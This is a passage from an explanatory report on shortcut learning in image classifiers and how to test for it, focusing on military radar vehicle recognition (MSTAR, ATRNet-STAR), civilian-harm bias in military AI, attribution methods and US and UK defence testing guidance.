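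Favouring a large margin can lead a classifier to rely on a shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, gave a linear classifier one cue that was always right and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time in training. The shortcut's values were ten times as large, so a small weight on it produced a wide margin. Another 298 inputs were pure noise. The classifier learned to label all 1,000 training examples correctly. When the researchers reversed the association so that the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, accuracy fell below 40%, which is worse than guessing.

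The classifier used the shortcut to fit most of the training examples and noise to fit the exceptions, so shortcut learning and overfitting can occur together. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time where the shortcut held and about 30% where it didn't. A test on held-out data from the training conditions would have shown about 84% accuracy, which many buyers would find acceptable. The classifier had fewer parameters than training examples, so excess size did not cause the problem. When Puli and colleagues changed the error measure to discourage very large margins, reliance on shortcuts fell in several image and language tasks, which supports their explanation.

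Neural networks can draw curved boundaries, and researchers often describe their implicit bias as a simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary it requires. A cue is simple if a single threshold separates the two classes, and complex if the classes alternate in seven bands. In one experiment, the simple cue allowed 95% accuracy and each of the complex ones allowed 100%. The networks reached about 95%, and their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers scrambled the simple cue. The same networks scored 100% when trained without the simple cue, so they could learn the complex cues and had enough data to do so.

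In another of their experiments, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained only on the photographs. Swapping the photographs made practically no difference to the networks' answers or confidence, so high confidence in such a network does not mean that several features of the picture agree. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies this result. It examined the strongest components of networks trained on the same task and found that the networks do generally register the photographs, though their answers may still depend on the digit.

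*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a simple cue can keep a small network from learning a more complex one. In the task it studies, the correct answer depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone, while a third input agrees with the answer in most examples. The network's reliance on the third input grows exponentially at first. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, which leaves too little error for it to learn the real rule. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and zero on the exceptions, even with enough data for the network to have learned the real rule had the shortcut been absent. The proof requires exceptions to become rarer as the number of inputs grows. Preliminary evidence suggests that if their share stays constant, the network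 eventually learns the real rule as well but keeps the shortcut.

The strength of simplicity bias varies with the training method, and the bias does not always do harm. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that Adam resists it more than plain gradient descent and copes better with misleading cues. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) found a case in which plain gradient descent did better than Muon, a newer and faster method that learns strong and weak cues at the same pace. They added a single bright pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, in a different position for each digit, and then tested networks on pictures in which the pixel and the digit disagreed. A network trained by gradient descent on small batches mostly classified these pictures by the digit, while one trained on the same data with Muon mostly classified them by the pixel. When the researchers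 made the pixel brighter, Muon did better than gradient descent.

*From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that training on small batches of pictures restores the Muon optimizer's tendency to learn stronger cues first. A contractor who changes the training method or the batch size to save time may therefore change which cues a detector relies on, even if the data stay the same.

The amount of data also affects which rule a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels:

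total cost = bits to describe the rule + number of examples × extra bits per example

Suppose that a background rule takes 100 bits to state, plus 0.5 bits per picture to record what it fails to predict, while a vehicle rule takes 1,000 bits plus 0.1 per picture. The background rule needs fewer bits in total up to 2,250 pictures, and the vehicle rule needs fewer above that. A third rule works out from small details where each picture was taken and gives the answer that is usual there. If it takes 10,000 bits to state and none per picture, it needs the fewest bits above 90,000 pictures, but it may fail in any new place.

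These figures are invented, but Marty and colleagues found the same kind of sequence in networks that could classify digits by shape, by colour or by watermarks specific to each source. More data can therefore help at first and harm later. It helps only if the right cue is a better predictor than the shortcut across the collection, which the outline was not in the tank and truck example.

### Cues that stand for people

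Some cues are traits shared by a group of people, such as gender. In another test by Sarridis and colleagues, models classified people in photographs as blond or not blond. Gender served as a shortcut because few of the men were blond, and models typically did worst on blond men. Mistakes about hair colour do little damage, but armed forces also use AI to judge who is a fighter and where civilians are, and similar mistakes there could do more harm.

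The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examined such uses in its 2025 study *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*. The study draws on interviews and a workshop with 15 experts, who discussed hypothetical cases, so it explains how harm could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. SIPRI is mainly concerned with what the law of war requires, and it traces the harm to two kinds of error.

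The first is misidentification, in which a system classifies civilians or civilian objects as lawful targets. This is most likely where fighters wear no uniform and a system has to rely on proxies, which are indirect signs of something it can't measure. Bruun and Bo, the SIPRI researchers who summarised the report for a Red Cross blog, give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy, although migrant workers may use them widely. Similarly, a system that has learned to associate groups of armed young men with the enemy may mistake men who are hunting, or firing into the air at a celebration, for enemy fighters.

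The weighting from the tank and truck example also applies to the migrant workers. Suppose that 90% of the fighters in the training data used prepaid cards, but only 5% of the civilians did. The card then gets a weight of ln 18 = 2.89, about the same as the sand. In a district where 60% of civilians use prepaid cards, the correct weight is only ln 1.5 = 0.41, but the system still adds 2.89 to the score of every worker who uses one. SIPRI notes that a system would combine such a proxy with other signs. This helps if the signs are independent, but less so if the same workers also change address often and travel in groups.

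The second error is failing to detect people who are present. A system trained without pictures of people in wheelchairs may miss them when it estimates how many civilians are near a target. One that uses phone activity as a sign of civilian presence may miss people with little access to phones. The population can also change after training. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict, so data from before a war would under-represent them. With either error, an autonomous weapon can cause the harm directly, whereas a decision-support system causes it only if somebody acts on its output.

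SIPRI uses "bias" only for an unintended inclination towards or against people that is systemic and unfair. It sets aside the neutral sense, in which a weapon designed to pick out one type of enemy tank is biased towards that tank, because governments are concerned about unfairness. Its definition therefore leaves out most dataset bias and implicit bias of training, such as reliance on sand or on a bright pixel, unless they lead to unfair treatment of people. SIPRI also excludes missed lawful targets. If a weapon overlooks women fighters because its training pictures showed only men, SIPRI considers this a military problem but not a humanitarian one. This exclusion makes the definition too narrow for checking whether a system is right for the right reasons, since the same gap in the data could make a system miss both women fighters and women civilians.

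Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* defines bias more broadly, as a systematic mismatch between the world a system was built or trained for and the world it is used in. This covers the tanks on sand as well as a system that treats anyone with a gun as a threat and so flags farmers guarding livestock. In another of the article's examples, a system might mistake road crews, who dig at night because it is cooler, for insurgents planting bombs. In Gaza, according to the article, frequently changing phone numbers can count towards classifying someone as a combatant, but civilians often change numbers because they have lost their phone or service in the fighting.

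The different kinds of bias can reinforce one another. If most pictures of armed men in a collection come from battles, weapons will usually appear with the label "fighter" because of how people gathered the data. A weapon's outline is also a simpler cue than what a group of men is doing, so the network may learn to rely on it even if the collection includes some hunters. The resulting mistakes mainly affect communities where civilians carry guns. Demographic bias can also arise without training, if a programmer writes software that treats the prepaid card as a sign of the enemy.

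*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that simplicity bias can widen gaps in accuracy between groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups are harder for a network to learn. A detector trained on equal numbers of pictures of people in wheelchairs and people on foot could therefore still miss people in wheelchairs more often.

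## Testing whether the answer depends on the target

Since a randomly chosen test set repeats the shortcut, a tester needs pictures in which the target and the shortcut point to different answers, or in which one of them is missing. The work goes in this order:

1. Write down what the answer ought to depend on.
2. List everything else that varied with the class while people were collecting the data.
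3. Remove, isolate or swap each of those cues and see how the answers change.
4. Test in places that contributed nothing to training.
5. Report accuracy in the worst condition beside the average.

Radar images of vehicles are a well-documented military example. Researchers have used the same public collection since the 1990s, and some noticed a shortcut in it long before today's networks existed.

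### What should identify a vehicle on radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images of the ground by day or night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the vehicle blocks the radar. The rest of the image is clutter, the radar return from the surrounding ground.

The answer should depend on the vehicle and its shadow, because both carry information about the vehicle's shape. Clutter should not affect it, since a T-72 tank is still a T-72 in a different field. Other tasks may have different acceptable cues. For example, an analyst searching a wide area for hidden vehicles has good reason to look along roads and tree lines. The tester should agree on the acceptable cues with the system's users before seeing any results, because it is easy to justify a cue that has just produced a high score.

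The standard collection of radar images is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US military released in the 1990s. It shows ten types of military vehicle on flat grassland. In the usual test, networks train on images from a radar pointed 17° below the horizontal, then classify images taken at 15° with about 99% accuracy. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020), a survey of methods that use MSTAR, lists background correlation among MSTAR's major flaws. Programs can reach high recognition rates even when the target is absent from the image.

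Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, estimate that more than half of the research on SAR target recognition still relies on MSTAR. They built a larger dataset to replace it, also called ATRNet-STAR. They collected the data by flying a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, a wood, an area of sand and stones, and an area of bare soil.

The details of the MSTAR collection are not public, so working out what else varied with the type of vehicle is partly guesswork. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that the height, density and moisture of grass all affect the radar return, so two patches of the same flat field can look different. The documentation of ATRNet-STAR gives testers more detail. Only 11 of the 40 types appear on bare soil, so a network that recognises bare soil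 can rule out the other 29. Liu and colleagues also mention that they seldom moved the vehicles because doing so took time and money. A patch of ground may therefore identify the one vehicle that was parked on it.

### Taking the vehicle out of the picture

The most direct check is to hide the vehicle and see whether a network can still identify it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, did this for both collections. Shaya marked a square around the vehicle in every image and trained separate copies of ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image network, on four kinds of input: the full image, the image with the square blacked out, only the contents of the square, and only a map of the square's location. The map tested whether a vehicle's position revealed its type. The square was the same size for every vehicle in a given test, so it could not reveal how large the vehicle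 was. Shaya repeated each training run with three random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices made during training) and averaged the results.

| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle removed | 73.3% | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle alone | 98.5% | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
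| Position of the square alone | – | 5.2% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Chance | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Removing a square containing the vehicle from an MSTAR image leaves only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still classified the vehicle correctly from that frame 73.3% of the time. Removing a smaller square, which left more ground visible, raised accuracy only to 74.9%, so the information is not confined to the ground right beside the vehicle. A small network trained from scratch on a frame 8 pixels wide scored 39.9%, about four times chance.

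ATRNet-STAR has more varied scenes, but accuracy from the background alone is even higher relative to chance. The 63.3% in the second column is 25 times what guessing would achieve. Part of the reason may be that Liu and colleagues' official split of the images is random. Shaya warns that images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and that a random split puts them in both the training and test sets. The network may therefore have seen almost the same patch of ground in training.

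Some of the 63.3% may also come from the vehicle, because the end of its shadow can extend beyond the masked square. When the radar looks down at 15°, a car 1.5 metres high casts a shadow about 1.5 / tan 15° = 5.6 metres long. The square is 80 pixels wide, which is roughly 10 to 12 metres if a pixel covers about as much ground as the finest detail the radar can resolve, so it reaches only 5 or 6 metres from the car's centre. A tester who wants to remove a target has to remove everything it causes in the image, and it helps to look at a few dozen masked pictures before trusting the result.

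As Shaya recounts, R. Schumacher and K. Rosenbach showed in 2004 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting clutter shared by the training and test images. Schumacher and J. Schiller showed the same thing again in 2005. They warned against assuming that such scores would hold in real conditions. Researchers still used MSTAR as their main benchmark for another two decades.

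### Moving to new scenes

For the last two columns of the table, Shaya trained the networks only on images from the sandy area and the bare soil, then tested them on other images from those scenes and on images from the city, the factory and the wood. Accuracy on full images fell from 96.8% in the familiar scenes to 22.8% in the new ones. For networks that had seen only the background, it fell from 75.6% to 6.9%, so what they had learned about the ground was almost useless elsewhere.

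Networks given only the vehicle scored 30.8% in the new scenes, compared with 22.8% for networks given the whole image, and they did better in all three scenes. The two sets of networks differed only in whether they were given the surroundings, so the surroundings had made the full-image networks worse in the new scenes, although they had seemed to help in the familiar ones.

Removing the background recovers only 8 of the 74 points that the full-image networks lost. The true effect of the background could be larger, because the square still contains a good deal of ground. A typical vehicle in ATRNet-STAR fits in a box of 45 by 45 pixels, about a third of the square's area. But the vehicles also look different in the new scenes. Liu and colleagues describe buildings and roadside trees that hide part of a vehicle, and trees whose echoes overlap the vehicle's own. Even a network that relied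 entirely on the vehicle would make mistakes in these scenes, so a drop in accuracy in a new place doesn't prove that a network was using a shortcut.

The angle of the radar causes the same difficulty. Shaya trained networks on equal amounts of data from different angles and tested them at angles they had not seen. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Shortcuts probably don't cause most of this loss, since a vehicle reflects radar differently when seen from above.

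But an uneven choice of angles can create a shortcut. In another experiment, Shaya gave the network images of 30 types of vehicle at both 15° and 60°, but images of the other ten types only at 15°. At 60°, the network recognised those ten types 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had any training images at 60°. It assigned 89.5% of the images of the ten types to one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle. Shaya attributes this to the network treating a steep view as a sign of those 30 types. An army can photograph its own vehicles from every angle, but can rarely do so with an enemy's. A recogniser trained on those images might therefore mistake an enemy vehicle, seen from an unfamiliar angle, for one of the army's own.

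#### A radar network with more training

A network already trained on many radar images might rely more on the vehicle. SARATR-X is a foundation model, which its developers trained on a large general collection of about 180,000 SAR images so that others could adapt it to particular tasks. In the first stage of training, it learned to fill in hidden parts of images.

SARATR-X and ConvNeXt both scored 99.1% on full images from MSTAR, and SARATR-X scored half a point higher on the random split of ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, 5.9 and 4.2 points more than ConvNeXt. In the new scenes, it scored 16.8% on full images and 26.1% on the vehicle alone. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. A possible reason is that learning to fill in hidden parts of radar images teaches a network a lot about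 ground texture, but Shaya did not test this.

The experiment does not quite support the conclusion. Shaya trained SARATR-X on images without vehicles and found that it could extract more information from the background than ConvNeXt. SARATR-X might use the background less when the vehicle is visible. The results do show that more radar training did not solve the problem of new scenes.

Shaya, the study's sole author, tested one foundation model, adapted it in one way, and used a limited number of training images per vehicle type. ATRNet-STAR contains only civilian vehicles, so its figures may not apply to tanks and missile launchers. The MSTAR result is better supported because several earlier groups found the same effect with other networks.

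#### The worst scene beside the average

Liu and colleagues published results for ten networks on the same change of scene. Four of them show how much an average can hide:

| Network | Random split | All new scenes | Woodland only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARATR-X | 96.4% | 19.5% | 2.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 96.0% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| HDANet | 89.1% | 33.6% | 27.6% |
| LDSF | 88.2% | 29.7% | 26.3% |

A buyer who looked only at the first column would choose SARATR-X, which is about as accurate as guessing in woodland. HDANet, which also learns to mark out the vehicle in the image, is 7 points worse on the random split but ten times as accurate in woodland. The average over the new scenes understates this difference because only about 5% of the test images come from the wood, so a network could get all of them wrong and lose only about 5 points. An army that expects to fight in forests needs to see the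 woodland figure separately.

Reporting results separately for each condition also shows which changes don't affect the score much. When Liu and colleagues trained SARATR-X on one radar frequency band and tested it on another, it still scored 89.2%.

### Whether a network uses the cue

Training a network on the background alone shows that the background contains enough information to predict the class, but not whether a separate network trained on full images uses that information. On MSTAR, the vehicle alone is enough for 98.5% accuracy, so a network trained on full images could in principle score 99% while ignoring the ground completely. The 73.3% accuracy from the background alone therefore doesn't measure the share of the full-image network's answers that come from the background.

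To find out what a finished network uses, a tester has to change the images and leave the network alone. Shaya reports an experiment of this kind by Belloni and colleagues, who used a classifier that scored 98% on MSTAR. Blacking out the clutter in the test images lowered its accuracy to 33%, and blacking out the target lowered it to 27%. By this measure, the ground was nearly as important to the classifier as the vehicle. But the classifier had not been trained on images of vehicles surrounded by black, so some of its mistakes may have come from the unfamiliar look of the images. Shaya avoided this problem by masking the training images as well, but this meant testing a different network from the one in question.

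Swapping backgrounds is a way around the dilemma. Geng and colleagues replaced the clutter in MSTAR test images with other real clutter, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%, according to Shaya. The altered images still looked like ordinary radar images, except for possible traces where the target and the new background were joined.

A swap can also work when nobody knows the right answer. If a tester moves an image of an unidentified vehicle onto different ground, the network's answer should stay the same, whether or not it is correct. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, recommends it when testers don't know the correct output. The change may be one that should not affect the output, or one that should alter it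 in a known way, as when a tester replaces one vehicle with another on the same ground.

#### Dividing the score between regions

Masking one region at a time can mislead when different regions give the network the same information. Suppose the network can identify a tank from either the vehicle or the ground around it. Hiding only the vehicle won't change the answer, because the ground is still visible, and hiding only the ground won't change it either. A tester might conclude that the network uses neither.

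The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by adding the regions one at a time in every possible order. A region's value is the average amount by which it raises the score when its turn comes:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of regions other than i, |S| is the number of regions in S, and n is the total number of regions. v(S) is the network's score for the correct class when the regions in S are visible and a filler covers the rest. The factor in the first bracket is the share of all orderings of the regions in which exactly those in S come before region i.

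Two regions can be added in only two orders. Suppose a network's score for "tank" is 0 when the filler covers everything, 6 when only the vehicle is visible, 4 when only the ground is visible and 8 when both are. The ground adds 4 if it comes first and 8 − 6 = 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 3. The vehicle adds 6 if it comes first and 8 − 4 = 4 if it comes second, so its value is 5. The two values add up to the full score of 8, of which the ground contributes 37.5%.

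Li and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the target, the shadow and the clutter in MSTAR, using eight networks of different sizes. The table shows the results for four of these networks.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy | Share from target | Share from shadow | Share from clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.30 million | 95.70% | 44.52% | 19.57% | 35.91% |
| AM-CNN | 2.60 million | 97.17% | 53.23% | 19.69% | 27.08% |
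| ResNet50 | 23.53 million | 98.00% | 36.46% | 25.74% | 37.80% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 27.83 million | 98.19% | 27.35% | 22.96% | 49.69% |

ConvNeXtTiny was the most accurate of the eight networks, but it also drew the largest share of its score from clutter. AM-CNN drew the smallest share and was only one point less accurate. Limiting network size would not have prevented the problem, since A-ConvNet has only 0.3 million parameters and still drew more than a third of its score from clutter.

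Li and colleagues also looked for properties of the clutter that indicated the type of vehicle. One was the ratio between the average brightness of the target and that of the ground, which differed between types and followed nearly the same pattern in the training and test images. When they adjusted the brightness of the clutter so that this ratio no longer indicated the type, the share from clutter fell. It remained substantial in the larger networks, probably because those networks also recognised the texture of the ground, which the adjustment did not change.

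The percentages depend on the filler. In the example with two regions, suppose that a different filler gives a score of 2 when it covers both regions and leaves the other scores unchanged. The ground's Shapley value falls from 3 to 2 and the vehicle's from 5 to 4, so the ground's share drops from 37.5% to 33.3%, although the network is the same. Li and colleagues used faint random noise because plain black resembles a radar shadow. Their shares are better for comparing networks under the same filler than for measuring any one network exactly. The shares divide up the score and do not count mistakes, so a share of 49.69% for clutter does not mean that half the answers would be wrong without it.

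Each method has its own gap, and some of them are impossible for a tester without the right access:

| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new network on the background | The background predicts the class | Whether the finished network uses it | The training data |
| Mask parts of test images | The finished network's answers change | Whether the mask itself caused the change | The ability to submit images |
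| Swap backgrounds | Answers follow the background | Whether visible joins had an effect | The same, and the outlines of the vehicles |
| Calculate Shapley values | A region raises the score for the right answer | How far the result depends on the filler | The network's scores |
| Test in new scenes | Accuracy falls | Which of many changes caused the fall | New images with reliable labels |

Several of these methods give consistent results for MSTAR. The background predicts the class, accuracy falls when the clutter changes, and the Shapley values for clutter are high. Together, these results are strong evidence that networks trained on MSTAR use the ground, which the 73.3% figure alone could not have established.

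### How many counterexamples a test needs

An ordinary test set often contains a few pictures that break the association, such as a tank on the wrong kind of ground. These are the informative ones, but there are usually too few to affect the score much. If 20 of 1,000 test images break the association, a network that gets all 20 wrong and everything else right still scores 98%.

Getting all 20 right is less reassuring than it sounds. If a network fails on a fraction p of such images, the probability that it passes 20 independent ones in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. This is 5% when p is about 14%. A tester who sees 20 passes can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%. The same calculation for other numbers gives:

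| Counterexamples, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the network makes no mistakes, a rough upper limit on its failure rate is 3 divided by the number of images. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 counterexamples with no mistakes, or about 470 with one.

If only 2% of naturally occurring images break the association, a tester would have to collect and label about 15,000 images to find 300. Testers can usually create them more cheaply by driving tanks onto the paved depot and trucks onto the sandy range, or by swapping backgrounds in existing images. However, created images cover only the associations that somebody thought of.

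The calculation also assumes that the images are independent. An aircraft that circles one tank can take 300 images in a few minutes, but neighbouring views are nearly identical and all show the same tank on the same ground, so together they may provide little more evidence than a handful of independent tests. Images of thirty vehicles in ten places would provide much better evidence.

### Equal scores, different networks

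When several rules fit the training data equally well, small details that nobody chose on purpose can decide which one a network learns.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same conditions as the training data. To see whether such networks also behave alike under other conditions, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, with the same settings but different random seeds. On the ordinary test, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical difference from the average) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points.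 A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated pictures.

Any two copies also gave different answers for about a quarter of ordinary photographs of certain household objects, and for about half of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. A much larger classifier, first trained on some 300 million pictures, was more accurate and more consistent, but its copies still varied far more on several kinds of distorted picture than on the ordinary test.

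The same thing happened with a medical system meant for real clinics. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random values with which the last stage of training began. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The researchers also compared the calibration of two versions, meaning how closely each version's stated confidence matched how often it was right. Calibration was nearly identical for the four familiar types of camera but clearly different for the new one. Similarly, two versions of a target recogniser could pass the same acceptance test and then give different answers, with different confidence, when the air force fits a new sensor.

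Results from radar recognition hint at this too. Shaya's version of ConvNeXt scored 20.0% in woodland and Liu and colleagues' version scored 4.2%, although both did well on the random split. The two versions differed in more than their random seeds, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Accuracy in the new scenes varied by less than a percentage point across Shaya's three seeds, which suggests that the overall failure there comes from the data and would happen again in almost any training run.

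If the data favour the background, retraining the network on the same data will not help. If several rules fit the data equally well, another run might produce a better network. A tester could train ten networks and keep the one that does best on the counterexamples, but would need a fresh set of counterexamples for the final test. In either case, a test result applies only to the parameters tested, so a network retrained with a new random seed needs to be tested again, even if its accuracy on the old test set is the same.

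### What official guidance asks for

US guidance already contains much of this reasoning. DoD's guidebook explains that testers can try only a small fraction of all possible inputs, so a model may pass by luck. The people who depend on it therefore need assurance that it is "making decisions for the right reasons". Accuracy can also mislead. In DoD's example, a program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack would be useless, even though it would be right 99.99999% of the time.

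Some of the guidebook's advice would not catch a shortcut. It describes the common practice of setting aside 10% to 30% of the data for testing, and tells testers to verify that the portions are statistically similar. If they are, the test set repeats the association between tanks and sunshine. The guidebook's advice to check whether categories and situations occur together as often in the data as in the mission is more useful, because a tester who followed it would notice that every tank in the collection stands on sand.

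DoD (2024) set stricter rules two months earlier in a manual on operational testing. The manual requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. The set must include cases unlike those in training, to show whether the system copes with changing conditions. The manual also suggests judging a test by how much its data differ from the training data and how closely they match the place where the system will operate.

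These requirements make a test more likely to expose a shortcut, but they do not guarantee it. If the tanks in images from a new desert also stand on sand and the trucks on paving, the network can still pass by following the background, even though the data are new. The test set needs cases that contradict the particular cue, and someone must list the cues before choosing those cases. The manual calls for a test set with "statistical significance" but leaves the number of examples to each programme.

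DoD also tells testers to take into account that repeated training runs on the same data can produce different models. The guidebook adds that performance changes every time developers retrain a model with new data, by an amount that is generally unpredictable. Both documents therefore support repeating the tests after each update. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI, including language models, or to systems that learn by trial and error. The department, now called the Department of War, still lists guidance on testing AI-enabled systems on its *Developmental Test and Evaluation* page.

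The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, states that compliance with its policies and ethical principles depends on how a system does its task, not on what the task is. The ministry calls the directive an aiming point because many of the supporting tools are still in development. According to *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, the directive requires teams to demonstrate performance across operational contexts, including boundary conditions and realistic edge cases. The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* advises testers to try to make the system misbehave, and says that if they find no negative evidence, they probably have not looked hard enough.

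Whether testers can follow such advice often depends on the contract. Anyone can mask a vehicle in a test image, but training a network on the background alone requires the developer's training data. The US manual tells test organisations to help write contracts that give them access to that data and to the trained models. According to the DoD guidebook, in some cases the government cannot submit images to the model separately from the rest of the system. Testers then have to look for the typical failures of machine learning in the behaviour of the whole system. In Britain, CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that the ministry's requirements to monitor performance and to renew assurance after each change to a model have not yet become concrete contract terms. A supplier could therefore deliver a retrained network without having to pay for a new set of tests.

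## Using explanation maps to find the cue

Swapping backgrounds can expose only the cues that testers thought to swap. Testers use explanation maps and a few related tools to find cues they hadn't thought of. Thomas Dietterich's team, for example, learned about the bubbles in its insect photographs from a saliency map, which is one kind of explanation map. Some of these tools, however, produce convincing pictures that depend very little on the network being tested.

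### Covering one patch at a time

The simplest kind of map shows how a detector's score changes when each part of a picture is hidden. Suppose a detector reports a tank when its score is above zero. It gives 6.0 to a photograph of a tank on grass, with a white range marker in the lower left corner. A tester divides the picture into nine patches and covers each in turn with a grey square. The table gives the score with each patch covered and, in brackets, the drop from 6.0.

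| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5.9 (0.1) | 5.8 (0.2) | 5.9 (0.1) |
| **Middle** | 5.6 (0.4) | 4.6 (1.4) | 5.5 (0.5) |
| **Bottom** | 2.4 (3.6) | 5.3 (0.7) | 5.9 (0.1) |

Colouring each patch by its drop gives an occlusion map. The brightest patch contains the marker, and its drop is more than twice that of the patch with most of the tank. The map gives the tester a reason to investigate the marker, but it doesn't prove that this answer depended on the marker, because the detector still reports a tank when the marker is covered (the score of 2.4 is above zero).

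Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, applied the method to groups of radar images from MSTAR. They first shifted and rotated the images so that every vehicle was in the same place and faced the same way. Then they covered a square of 11 by 11 pixels, recorded the share of images that the network still classified correctly, moved the square five pixels and repeated the process. The areas that mattered most differed with the type of vehicle and its orientation, but the top of the vehicle and the parts facing the radar were especially important. The method is slow because the network has to classify each image again for every position of the square, and an image 128 pixels wide has 24 × 24 = 576 positions.

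### Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and counterfactuals

A gradient map takes only one calculation back through the network. Software calculates how the score would change with each point of the picture, whereas in training it calculates how the error changes with each parameter. In the network with eleven parameters, the gradients are 0.96, −0.60 and 0.36 for the first picture and 1.38, −1.23 and −0.20 for the second. These gradients hold for small changes, so the tester can't use them to work out what would happen if a whole object disappeared.

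Some tools estimate how much each point contributed to the score by multiplying its gradient by its brightness. In the first picture, the contributions are 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.86, −0.60 × 0.2 = −0.12 and 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18. Together with the constants, they add up to the score of 0.904. A drawback is that a black point, which has a brightness of zero, always gets a contribution of zero, however sensitive the network is to it.

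Grad-CAM works with patterns instead of single points. Many image networks slide small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a coarse grid of numbers showing where its pattern appears. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last such layer and calculates the average gradient of the "tank" score over each grid, which serves as that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the picture:

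map = max(0, a₁G₁ + a₂G₂ + … + aₙGₙ)

The G's are the grids and the a's are their weights. If a barrel-like pattern has a value of 2 in the centre and a weight of 0.5, the centre gets 1. If a pattern for rough grass has a value of 1 in a corner and a weight of 3, the corner gets 3 and is the brightest part of the map.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the network for pictures close to the one in question. The software divides the picture into patches, makes many copies with random patches hidden, and records the network's score for each copy. It then fits the surrogate, a weighted sum over the patches, to these scores, counting the copies most like the original more heavily, and takes each patch's weight as its importance.

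The weights can mislead if the weighted sum fits badly. Suppose the score is 6 when the turret, the marker or both are visible, and 0 when neither is. If all four copies count equally, the best-fitting sum starts at 1.5 and adds 3 for each visible object, so it is wrong by 1.5 on every copy. It also implies that hiding the marker would lower the score by 3, but hiding it while the turret stays visible would not change the score.

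A counterfactual example is an input changed just enough to flip the network's answer, as Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*. If removing the marker changes the answer from "tank" to "no tank", comparing the two pictures reveals the cue. But the smallest change that flips an answer is often faint noise, like the noise that made a network label the panda a gibbon, and a tester learns little about tanks from it. Useful counterfactuals therefore have to look realistic, but software that generates realistic pictures may also make unrequested changes. The chest X-ray editing tool RoentMod addresses this difficulty, and the paper *RoentMod* (2025) criticises an earlier image generator for such unwanted additions.

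| Tool | Question it answers | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion map | How far does the score fall if this patch is hidden? | The ability to submit images and read scores |
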